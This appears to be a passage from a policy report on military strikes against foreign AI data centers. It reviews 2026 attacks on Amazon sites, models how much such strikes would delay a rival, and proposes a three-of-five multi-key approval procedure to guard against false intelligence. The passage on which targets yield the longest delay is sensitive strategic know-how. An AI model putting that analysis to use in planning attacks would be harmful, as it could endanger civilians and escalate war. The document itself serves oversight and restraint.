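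Amazon divides its Emirati data centers into three zones so that customers can keep running if one fails. Iranian drone strikes knocked out two of the three, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Separate zones protect well against a fire or power cut, but an enemy can hit several at once. Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* reported that banks and payment services were among the customers affected, and that Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage. The American military runs some AI software on Amazon's cloud but has not disclosed whether the attack affected its operations.

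Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon. It also published a list of technology targets that included Microsoft, Google, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle sites. According to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026), Iran said such facilities are legitimate targets despite their civilian owners because they serve as "functional extensions of adversarial power".

Iran's strikes show that a state will attack commercial data centers and that a few drones can disable them. They are weaker evidence for MAIM, because Iran was trying to hurt an enemy in a war that had already begun, not to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and there is no sign that the sites were training advanced models. The United Arab Emirates also has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A MAIM strike could harm civilians in a similar way, since a data center that trains models for an army may also process payments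 for a bank.

Military writers expect more attacks of this kind. In *Data Center Warfare* (2026), Vogt and Kollars predict that the largest AI campuses will become high-value targets and that new clusters of data centers could change defense planning in the Indo-Pacific.

### What the think tank recommended

*Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, would affect competition between the United States and China. It assumes that AGI already exists or soon will. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote the paper. One of its nine recommendations is that officials hold an exercise to work out what might lead Washington to act against a Chinese AGI project, and how. Another is to prepare to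 reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

Neither the summary nor the list of recommendations mentions bombing, which entered the public debate through press coverage. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that data centers "can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (蕃新聞, 2026), from a Taiwanese news site, reports that Stokes told an online event in early September that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to judge whether extreme measures were necessary. He accepted that strikes could lead to general war.

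Recommending an exercise is much milder than recommending a strike, and an exercise might well persuade officials that a strike would be a bad idea. Stokes's question about intelligence is also the right one to ask early, because a government that hasn't decided what counts as enough evidence will be tempted to settle for whatever it has.

The summary gives two reasons to be cautious about an attack. AGI might not arrive at a definite, observable moment, and a state that had it would not automatically become dominant, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth or military strength. Analysts could therefore misjudge the danger even if they correctly concluded that China had built AGI. The summary also describes AGI as less central so far to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley's.

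Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, responded that China should treat such an attack as a declaration of war and strike American bases and data centers in the region, as well as targets in the United States. Hu does not set policy, and he said his aim was to deter a war, but a president could hardly assume that China's leaders would respond more mildly. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called it reckless to bomb data centers over how China might use them in the future.

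### How a conventional strike is approved

A strike package is the set of targets, weapons, forces and timings that a commander approves together for one attack. In the American system, work on a package begins with target nominations. Intelligence analysts compile a file on each proposed target, covering what it does, exactly where it is and why destroying it would help. Staff check the nominations against a no-strike list of places such as hospitals and embassies, and a targeting board ranks those that remain.

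Military lawyers then ask whether each target makes an effective contribution to military action and whether destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A data center that processes an army's targeting data could meet this test during a war, but a strike on one that is training a model that might help an army next year would be much harder to justify. Lawyers in Washington separately consider whether the United States may use force at all. States may defend themselves against an armed attack and, according to many lawyers, against one that is about to happen, but training a model is neither.

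Next, analysts estimate the harm to civilians. They check whether homes or other civilian buildings are close enough to be damaged. If so, they consider a smaller bomb or a different fuse, and if the risk remains, they estimate deaths from the number of people likely to be nearby by day and by night. This method suits harm from blast and fragments, but is much less suited to predicting what happens when a strike causes a hospital hundreds of miles away to lose its records. Putting data centers in remote places, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, would therefore reduce the harm that is easiest to estimate but do little about other harm, such as the loss of hospital records.

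The expected harm and the political sensitivity of the target determine who must approve the strike. Commanders can approve routine targets, while the most sensitive ones go to the defense secretary or the president. A first attack on mainland China would certainly go to the president. The order would pass through the defense secretary to the regional commander, and both could object, but neither has a veto. Congress might first hear of the strike from the report that the War Powers Resolution requires within 48 hours, which could arrive after the bombing is over.

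Several people check a target in this process, but they may all rely on the same information. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The Central Intelligence Agency had nominated a Yugoslav arms agency as a target but marked the wrong building. Reviewers checked the target against military databases, which still listed the embassy at its old address, so they found nothing wrong. China did not accept that the attack was a mistake.

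In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets, and AI tools helped staff build the strike packages. According to Dawn, the first 900 strikes took 12 hours, or one every 48 seconds on average. Dawn credits AI with this pace, although staff had presumably prepared many of the targets long before. The president approved the war, but he could not have studied 13,000 files, so officers must have approved nearly all of the targets.

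Such speed can reduce human review to a formality. Dawn cites reports that Israeli officers spent as little as 20 seconds on some of the people an AI system had recommended as targets in Gaza. Internal reviews put that system's accuracy at 90%, which would mean about 3,700 errors on a list of 37,000 people. A strike on a rival's AI project would involve far fewer targets, so people could spend days reviewing each one. But if an AI system had also written the assessment that China was close to superintelligence, reviewing the targets carefully would not correct an error in that assessment.

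### What a strike would gain

In July 2026 a researcher published a quantitative model of attacks on AI computing power. The model starts with the amount of computing needed to build superintelligence, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and forecasts when the United States and China would each reach it. It then subtracts the computing power an attack would destroy and recalculates the dates.

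| What the attacker destroys | Effect on the rival's schedule | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Most existing computing power, once | Very little delay | New chips soon replace the lost ones |
| Chip factories, once | A peak delay nearly ten times longer | Much less useful once the rival has installed enough chips |
| Both, once | Similar peak, but useful for longer | The rival can pool its surviving chips |
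| Both, and then most new data centers as they open | The longest delay | An open-ended bombing campaign |

Destroying existing chips achieves little, as a simple example shows. Suppose a country's computing power doubles every year and an attack destroys 90% of it without slowing construction. Over the next year, the country adds as much as it had before the attack, so it ends the year with 110% of the old total instead of 200%, which puts it about ten months behind. After two years it has 310% instead of 400% and is only about four months behind.

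In the model, no attack in the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of more than three years. Even that delay would require hitting several dozen targets, some with many separate buildings. The defender could recover much of the lost time by giving its leading company nine-tenths of its surviving computing power. Doing so nearly cancels the effect of a single attack on both data centers and chip factories.

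These figures depend on assumptions that may be wrong in either direction. The model assumes that the defender keeps building on schedule and that algorithms keep improving quickly on whatever chips survive. The delay would be longer if algorithmic progress slowed, or if investors refused to pay for new data centers after seeing others bombed. It would be shorter if China shot down some of the attackers, because the model takes the destruction as given. The model also leaves out attacks on anything other than computing power, such as the researchers. The three-year limit is a rough estimate, but there is a convincing reason for it: a country that is building quickly will soon have more chips than it lost.

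The model's finding about timing matters most for the decision. Attacks on chip factories work best early, when most of the chips the rival will need do not yet exist, but nobody then has good evidence that the project is dangerous. By the time the evidence is convincing, the rival already has most of its chips, and the attacker has to hit many data centers for a shorter delay. Officials who insist on strong evidence will therefore tend to approve a strike too late to get the longest delay, which requires acting on a forecast.

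The delay from a strike also has to be useful. Two extra years might allow negotiations or better safety research, but a country that has just been bombed will probably move its AI work into hardened military sites and trust the attacker less. The model's author expects both reactions.

### Weeks instead of minutes

A government considering a strike on a rival's AI data center has much longer to decide than a president during a nuclear attack, who might have ten minutes or less. Large data centers take many months to build and training runs often last for months, so a four-week review would usually give the rival about four more weeks of progress.

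Officials could have less time to decide if AI began to do AI research by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a tenfold speedup that would compress a decade of development into a year. At that rate, a four-week review would allow as much progress as 40 weeks did before. A finished model is also easy to copy and move, so a strike a day too late might destroy the building and leave the model intact. Officials would still have days, which is enough time to have a second group of analysts assess the evidence independently.

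The evidence about a foreign AI project would be much weaker than the evidence of a missile attack. Missile warning draws on independent sensors, and a false alarm normally becomes clear within about half an hour, when no missiles land, whereas a false report about an AI project may never be discovered. The rival's denials would not help, since it would deny a real project too, and a strike could destroy the records that would have shown the mistake.

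Even good analysts would raise many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose five of every 100 suspected projects are really close to superintelligence, and analysts correctly identify 80% of those but also wrongly flag 10% of the others. They would flag four dangerous projects and between nine and ten harmless ones, so a warning would be right only about 30% of the time. If a second team had the same error rates and worked from separate evidence, a warning from both would be right about 77% of the time. If the second team only reread the first team's sources, its agreement would add very little. (Nobody knows the real rates.)

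A rogue officer is a smaller worry with a strike on data centers than with nuclear weapons. One crew might bomb one building without orders, which could be enough to start a war, but an attack on several dozen sites needs thousands of people and the president's approval. The bigger danger is that everyone in the chain of command follows the rules but the assessment used to justify the strike is wrong.

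More time does not by itself prevent this error. Congress authorized force against Iraq in October 2002, and the invasion began five months later. The US government had claimed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Much of the evidence for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from a single defector, whose claims had reached American officials in many separate reports.

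## A multi-key procedure for strikes on AI data centers

No government or research group seems to have published a detailed procedure that requires several officials to approve an attack on a foreign AI project. The closest proposal is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft would allow any member state with "credible evidence" to sabotage or bomb a suspected superintelligence project as a last resort. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would review the attack only afterward.

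The draft requires the whole council's consent before inspectors can visit a suspected site, but one country can decide alone to bomb it. Scher and colleagues hope that short deadlines for inspections will persuade states to wait for the results. They accept that no treaty can stop a state from defending itself as it sees fit. That is probably true, but a state can make it harder for its own leaders to act on a bad report.

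The procedure below is an attempt to do that for the United States. It is based on the nuclear and cyber precedents but is not anyone's policy. Its time limits are guesses that officials could test in an exercise.

### Which attacks need keys

The president would need the keyholders' approval for any act meant to destroy, disable or corrupt a foreign AI project. This would include missile strikes, cyberattacks on cooling systems and tools that secretly spoil training runs. Spying would not need approval, because the keyholders need evidence and spies collect much of it. Stealing a copy of a model would count as spying if it left the original working.

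Sabotage code that hackers have planted but not yet used is a harder case. It has done no damage, but a rival who finds it may take it for an attack. Planting the code should therefore require multiple keys, and setting it off should require a second approval.

The rule should define attacks by their intended effect. A 2014 bill on war powers, which Congress never passed, covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that an attack with new AI-derived weapons might meet neither condition. A one-night raid on data centers would be too short to qualify. The rule should apply to an attack of any length, whether soldiers, contractors, AI agents or an ally acting at American request carry it out.

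### Who holds the keys

The five keyholders would be the vice president, the attorney general and the secretaries of state, defense and energy. Any three could approve an attack. The president would hold no key but would still have to give the order, so neither the president nor the keyholders could start an attack alone.

The director of national intelligence would present the evidence but hold no key, because an official whose agency wrote an assessment would find it hard to question it. The energy secretary would hold a key because the department's laboratories run some of the world's largest computers. The department's experts were also right in 2002 to doubt that the aluminum tubes Iraq was trying to buy were meant for uranium centrifuges. Most of the intelligence agencies disagreed, and the official assessment followed the majority. Keyholders should therefore receive dissenting views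 in the dissenters' own words.

A president can dismiss all of these officials except the vice president. To make dismissal less useful, a dismissed official's key would stay vacant for 90 days. If three keyholders refused and the president fired them, only two would be left to sign, which is not enough. A long vacancy would be reckless for nuclear retaliation, but it is tolerable for an attack that can wait. (A new administration's first appointees could sign at once, since the president can't have picked them to break a deadlock.)

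### What they certify

Each keyholder would sign four statements:

1. The site is what the analysts say it is.
2. The project is as advanced and as dangerous as they say.
3. The attack would be lawful.
4. The likely harm and risk of escalation are tolerable, given how much time the attack would gain.

Each official should vouch for more than their own field. Otherwise, because any three of the five can approve an attack, it could go ahead without the attorney general and without anyone having vouched that it was legal. As the one exception to the three-of-five rule, the other officials should not be able to outvote a written finding by the attorney general that an attack would be illegal.

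For the first statement, someone outside the targeting team would have to establish from current evidence who owns and uses the building. The reviewers who failed to recognize a target in Belgrade as the Chinese embassy had relied on the embassy's old address.

The second statement is much harder to support. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines for AI would work. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less connected it becomes to the danger behind it. The MIRI draft, for example, bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, but DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone could download in 2025, had used four or five times that many. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows what amount of training is dangerous. Still, a keyholder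 could correctly certify that a project had passed this limit and know almost nothing about the threat it posed. The statement should instead name the ability that officials fear, the evidence that the project has it or soon will, and what finding would prove them wrong.

Intelligence agencies may be unable to meet even that standard. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a rival's progress is harder to see than the proposers of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) acknowledge, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* finds it hard to imagine intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war. If so, honest keyholders would almost never sign the second statement, and the procedure would effectively ban such attacks.

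The third statement has to address doubt about the target. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the prevailing view is that an attacker who is unsure whether a building is a military target must treat it as civilian. The attacker must settle the question before the attack, whereas Iranian state television said that Iran had struck Amazon's data centers to identify their role in supporting the enemy. Past military use, such as training a model for an army, does not by itself make a data center a lawful target.

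These rules govern how a country fights, but the keyholders would also have to certify that the United States could lawfully use force at all. MIRI's draft treaty says that self-defense may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence, but nobody has signed it, so American officials could hardly rely on it.

Lawyers also disagree about how to count civilian losses inside the target. If an army uses part of a data center, the United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military target and leave the civilian servers in it out of the calculation. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count those servers. The fourth statement should give the expected harm under both methods, so that a keyholder doesn't approve a strike because the estimate left out most of the damage.

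### Waiting, expiry and recall

At least 14 days would pass between the request and the vote, which leaves time to ask the rival for an explanation. The MIRI draft gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge such a question and five days to answer it, and it requires access within 24 hours after the council calls for an inspection. All of this would fit within two weeks, even if the council took a few days to decide. Without a treaty, the United States could ask privately, but that would reveal what it suspected.

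An approval would expire after 30 days. To renew it, officials would need evidence gathered since the last vote, and the keyholders would review the whole case again. Staff also could not resubmit a refused request without new evidence. If they could resubmit the same weak case every month, a 0.9% chance of wrongful approval at each vote would add up to about 10% over a year, assuming the votes were independent.

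If any one keyholder could recall an approved attack, the rule would in effect require all five to agree. If each wrongly refused or was out of reach 10% of the time, a proper order would fail 41% of the time. A single keyholder should instead be able to pause the attack once, for 48 hours, after which three must confirm it. A pause would come too late for a missile in flight or a cyber tool that has lost contact with its server.

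The emergency exception would apply only when somebody is already using the data center for an attack that endangers lives, such as a cyberattack on hospitals. It would waive the 14-day waiting period but not the three signatures, since officials can sign within hours. Requiring only two signatures would raise the chance of wrongful approval from 0.9% to about 8%. A report that a rival will finish a superintelligence next week would not qualify, because the waiting period exists to check such claims. The MIRI draft is looser, letting states skip sanctions and other milder steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", a phrase that could describe almost any suspected superintelligence project.

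### A record that outsiders can check

Each keyholder would write down their reasons before hearing how the others intended to vote. The record would include those reasons, the evidence, the dissents and every refused request. Congress's intelligence committees would get a copy before the strike. They could not veto it, but officials might be more careful about what they signed if they knew that members of the other political party would read the record.

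American law already requires something like this for covert action. The president must normally tell the intelligence committees within 48 hours of approving an operation and before it begins. Patell and Guest note that in extraordinary circumstances the president can inform only eight congressional leaders, and that if he gives no advance notice, he must later explain why "in a timely fashion", which has no fixed meaning. They suggest replacing that phrase with a deadline. A multi-key procedure for strikes on AI data centers would need the same change, because a president would be most tempted to use these exceptions for covert sabotage of an AI project.

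The record could also provide error rates, which nobody has. The exercise that CNAS has recommended would be a good place to measure them. The organizers could include some fabricated cases, much as researchers planted errors for nurses to find, and count how many the keyholders approved.

### Three keys out of five

If each keyholder wrongly approves one improper request in ten and their errors are independent, the k-of-n formula gives about a 0.9% chance that at least three of the five will approve the same improper request.

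Now suppose that a shared intelligence error, such as a forged document, deceives all five 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases the old figure applies, so the chance of wrongful approval is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.009 ≈ 0.058

or about 5.8%. One official deciding alone would be wrong 14.5% of the time under the same assumptions. The keys still help, but most of the remaining risk comes from the shared error. (These calculations leave out the attorney general's power to stop an illegal attack.)

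| Rule | Shared error deceives everyone | Wrongful approval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any three of five | Never | 0.9% |
| Any three of five | 5% of the time | 5.8% |
| Any three of six | 5% of the time | 6.5% |
| Any four of six | 5% of the time | 5.1% |
| Any three of five, with better checking | 2% of the time | 2.8% |

Adding a sixth keyholder raises the risk of wrongful approval if three signatures are still enough, because one more person might wrongly sign. Requiring four of six lowers the risk only from 5.8% to 5.1% and makes a proper request somewhat more likely to fail.

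It would be more useful to have a second team assess the project from separate evidence and a challenger argue that the report is wrong. If they caught three-fifths of the shared errors, the risk would fall to 2.8%. Catching only about one in seven would reduce the risk as much as adding the sixth keyholder.

Nobody knows whether they would manage even that. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against its prevailing view, but Hamas still surprised Israel in October 2023. Officials may listen politely to someone whose job is to disagree and then ignore them. The challenger should at least have their own analysts, access to the raw intelligence and the right to learn who the sources are.

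Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, describes AI tools that help armed forces both select and validate targets. To keep its evidence separate, the second team should therefore work without the AI system that raised the alarm.

### A false report of a secret training run

A private company in a rival country might run ordinary chatbots on smuggled chips in a windowless building in a remote province. The building might use as much electricity as a small city, and the company might hide the smuggling by disguising the place as an aluminum smelter, including in official records. A defector could then mistakenly tell American intelligence that the army is training a superintelligence there.

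Three American agencies report the defector's claim, so it seems to have three sources. On the second day, the challenger traces each report back to him. That could end the matter, because the agencies' only other evidence is a disguised building.

If the request goes ahead anyway, the keyholders could honestly sign a statement that the site is a secret data center. But its power use doesn't show what the chips are doing, since running finished models for customers also takes a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues point out that training, at least with the methods of 2025, needs much faster connections between chips than running models does. Satellites can't see cables inside a building, but the second team might be able to find out within two weeks what networking equipment the company had bought. If it had bought only slow equipment, the claim about a training run would look much weaker.

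On the fifth day, the United States asks the rival government about the building. Provincial officials, who have taken bribes from the smugglers, tell their capital that it is a smelter. The rival government repeats this and refuses an inspection. American analysts know the answer is false and conclude that the rival is hiding a weapon. Asking the question has made the mistaken report more convincing, and three keyholders might now sign. The challenger's best argument would be that governments and companies hide things for many reasons, which is true but may sound weak by then.

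The procedure would probably fail against a careful forgery. If a third country wanted a war between the two powers, it could coach the defector, forge purchase records for fast networking equipment and plant matching messages where American spies would find them. The second team would have what looked like separate evidence, and the challenger might find nothing wrong. The lawyers would reason correctly from false facts, all five keyholders could sign in good faith, and the attack would probably take place well before the approval expired. Probably only somebody who got inside the building, or a source the forgers had missed, would reveal the truth.

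### Objections

The president chooses all the keyholders, and they serve under him or her. The 90-day vacancy makes it pointless to fire keyholders for refusing, but a president can choose loyal ones from the start, and their loyalty would lead them to make the same errors. If all five would approve the same 30% of improper requests out of loyalty, the chance of wrongful approval would be at least 30%, however good the evidence was. Nothing within the executive branch fully answers this objection. Congress could add a keyholder with a fixed term and protection from dismissal, but recent Supreme Court decisions have made such protection harder to defend.

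Adding keyholders also makes leaks more likely. This matters little for a bombing campaign, which would involve thousands of people anyway. A leak could do much more damage to a plan for a cyberattack, because only a small team may know about it and the rival could fix the security hole the same day. To limit leaks, keyholders could read the file in a guarded room without aides, but they would understand it less well. Some loss of secrecy is unavoidable with this procedure.

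Waiting may also mean missing a brief chance to act. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike. But a data center can't be moved in two weeks, and Delaney expects that any takeoff fast enough to matter would probably last months to years, which leaves time to notice and respond. He adds that a sudden breakthrough in algorithms could catch a rival off guard, though he thinks this would be surprising given how steady progress has been.

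A country would also lose less by waiting if it could withstand a rival's advanced AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want the United States to concentrate on surviving the arrival of advanced AI, whoever builds it first, by making its AI systems more resilient and preparing to counter an enemy's new weapons. But if a rival's superintelligence really would be decisive, there is no good answer for the rare case in which a two-week wait made the difference, and that case can only be weighed against the wars the wait would prevent.

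Requiring three officials to sign off on an attack would make it less certain, and might make the threat too weak to deter anyone. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* already gives reasons to doubt the threat's credibility, one being that sabotage might not stop a rival's progress. But a threat can deter without being certain. Delaney observes that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia is still deterred. Similarly, a rival could not count on three American officials refusing to approve an attack.

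A more accurate threat may even deter better. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* as a threat against projects that states perceive as imminent dangers to their survival. If those perceptions are often wrong, a rival that holds back may be bombed anyway, so it has less reason to hold back.

Emergency exceptions tend to grow. Patell and Guest recall that the executive branch argued that air strikes on Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities" and that strikes on Syria in 2018 were not war in the constitutional sense. A president could describe a data center as part of a continuing attack because its owner had once carried out a cyberattack. The three signatures would still be required, which limits the damage. Congress could also suspend the exception after two uses until it had reviewed both. Neither measure would stop a president and three keyholders who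 agreed to stretch the definition of a continuing attack.

The last objection is that the procedure could make an attack easier by spreading the blame. Each official may sign because four others are checking too, just as some nurses checked less carefully when a colleague would check after them. The Soufan Center (2026) describes a similar problem with AI targeting, where legal responsibility for errors becomes unclear if people rubber-stamp a machine's recommendation. Named votes with written reasons would help, because investigators could later see who had believed what.

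They would do little about the political effect. A president with three signatures and a thick file can present an attack as the result of a careful process. Staff who have a procedure for bombing data centers may also suggest bombing them more often than staff who don't. In the worked example, one official acting alone would approve 14.5% of improper requests, and the five keyholders would approve 5.8%. If the procedure made improper requests more than two and a half times as common, it would cause more wrongful attacks than it prevented. The only good reply is that the people who keep the record could watch for a rise in requests.

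### A brake that the rival can't see

A rival would feel safer if it knew that the United States could not attack based on a single bad report, and it would have less reason to hide its projects or strike first. But it can't watch the keyholders vote. A public promise to be careful is easy to make, and a government planning an attack would make the same promise.

Patell and Guest study the related problem of how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They cite permissive action links as evidence that states can credibly lock some weapons, but note that these locks restrain individuals and not the military as a whole. Giving keys to the president's advisers would also restrain the president, the most important individual. It would not restrain a government whose leading members all wanted to attack, which may be what the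 rival fears most.

Secrecy would make it even harder to reassure the rival. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of American AI include a detailed, largely classified framework for officials and a short, deliberately less specific public version. If the United States described its multi-key procedure only in the classified framework, the rival would know about the threat but not about the procedure that restrains its use.

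A public law would be more convincing than a secret directive, because a president would have to break it openly or persuade Congress to repeal it. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the country. A later president might also have different intentions. Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is already uncertain, since it may need only a little more confidence to decide against war. Congress could publish the number of keys and the rules for dismissal but keep the length of the waiting period secret, so a rival that learned of a request would not know how long it had to move its models.

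Even a well-known law would not establish who was behind a covert attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists difficult attribution among the ways AI sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence. If a Chinese training run failed, the United States could show Chinese officials that its record contained no approval for an attack, but they could not tell whether somebody had acted without one.

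A rival could be surer of a brake built into the data centers. In their notes on withdrawal from the treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. That would be far less deadly than bombing. But each switch would be a weapon that one foreign government could use alone, and a false report could lead it to do so within minutes. It might be safer to require two of three keys, with each government holding one and a neutral inspectorate holding the third. Neither government could then shut down the other's chips unless the inspectors agreed, and neither would have to trust the other's procedure. The governments would first have to find inspectors they both trusted and let them into their most secret data centers.
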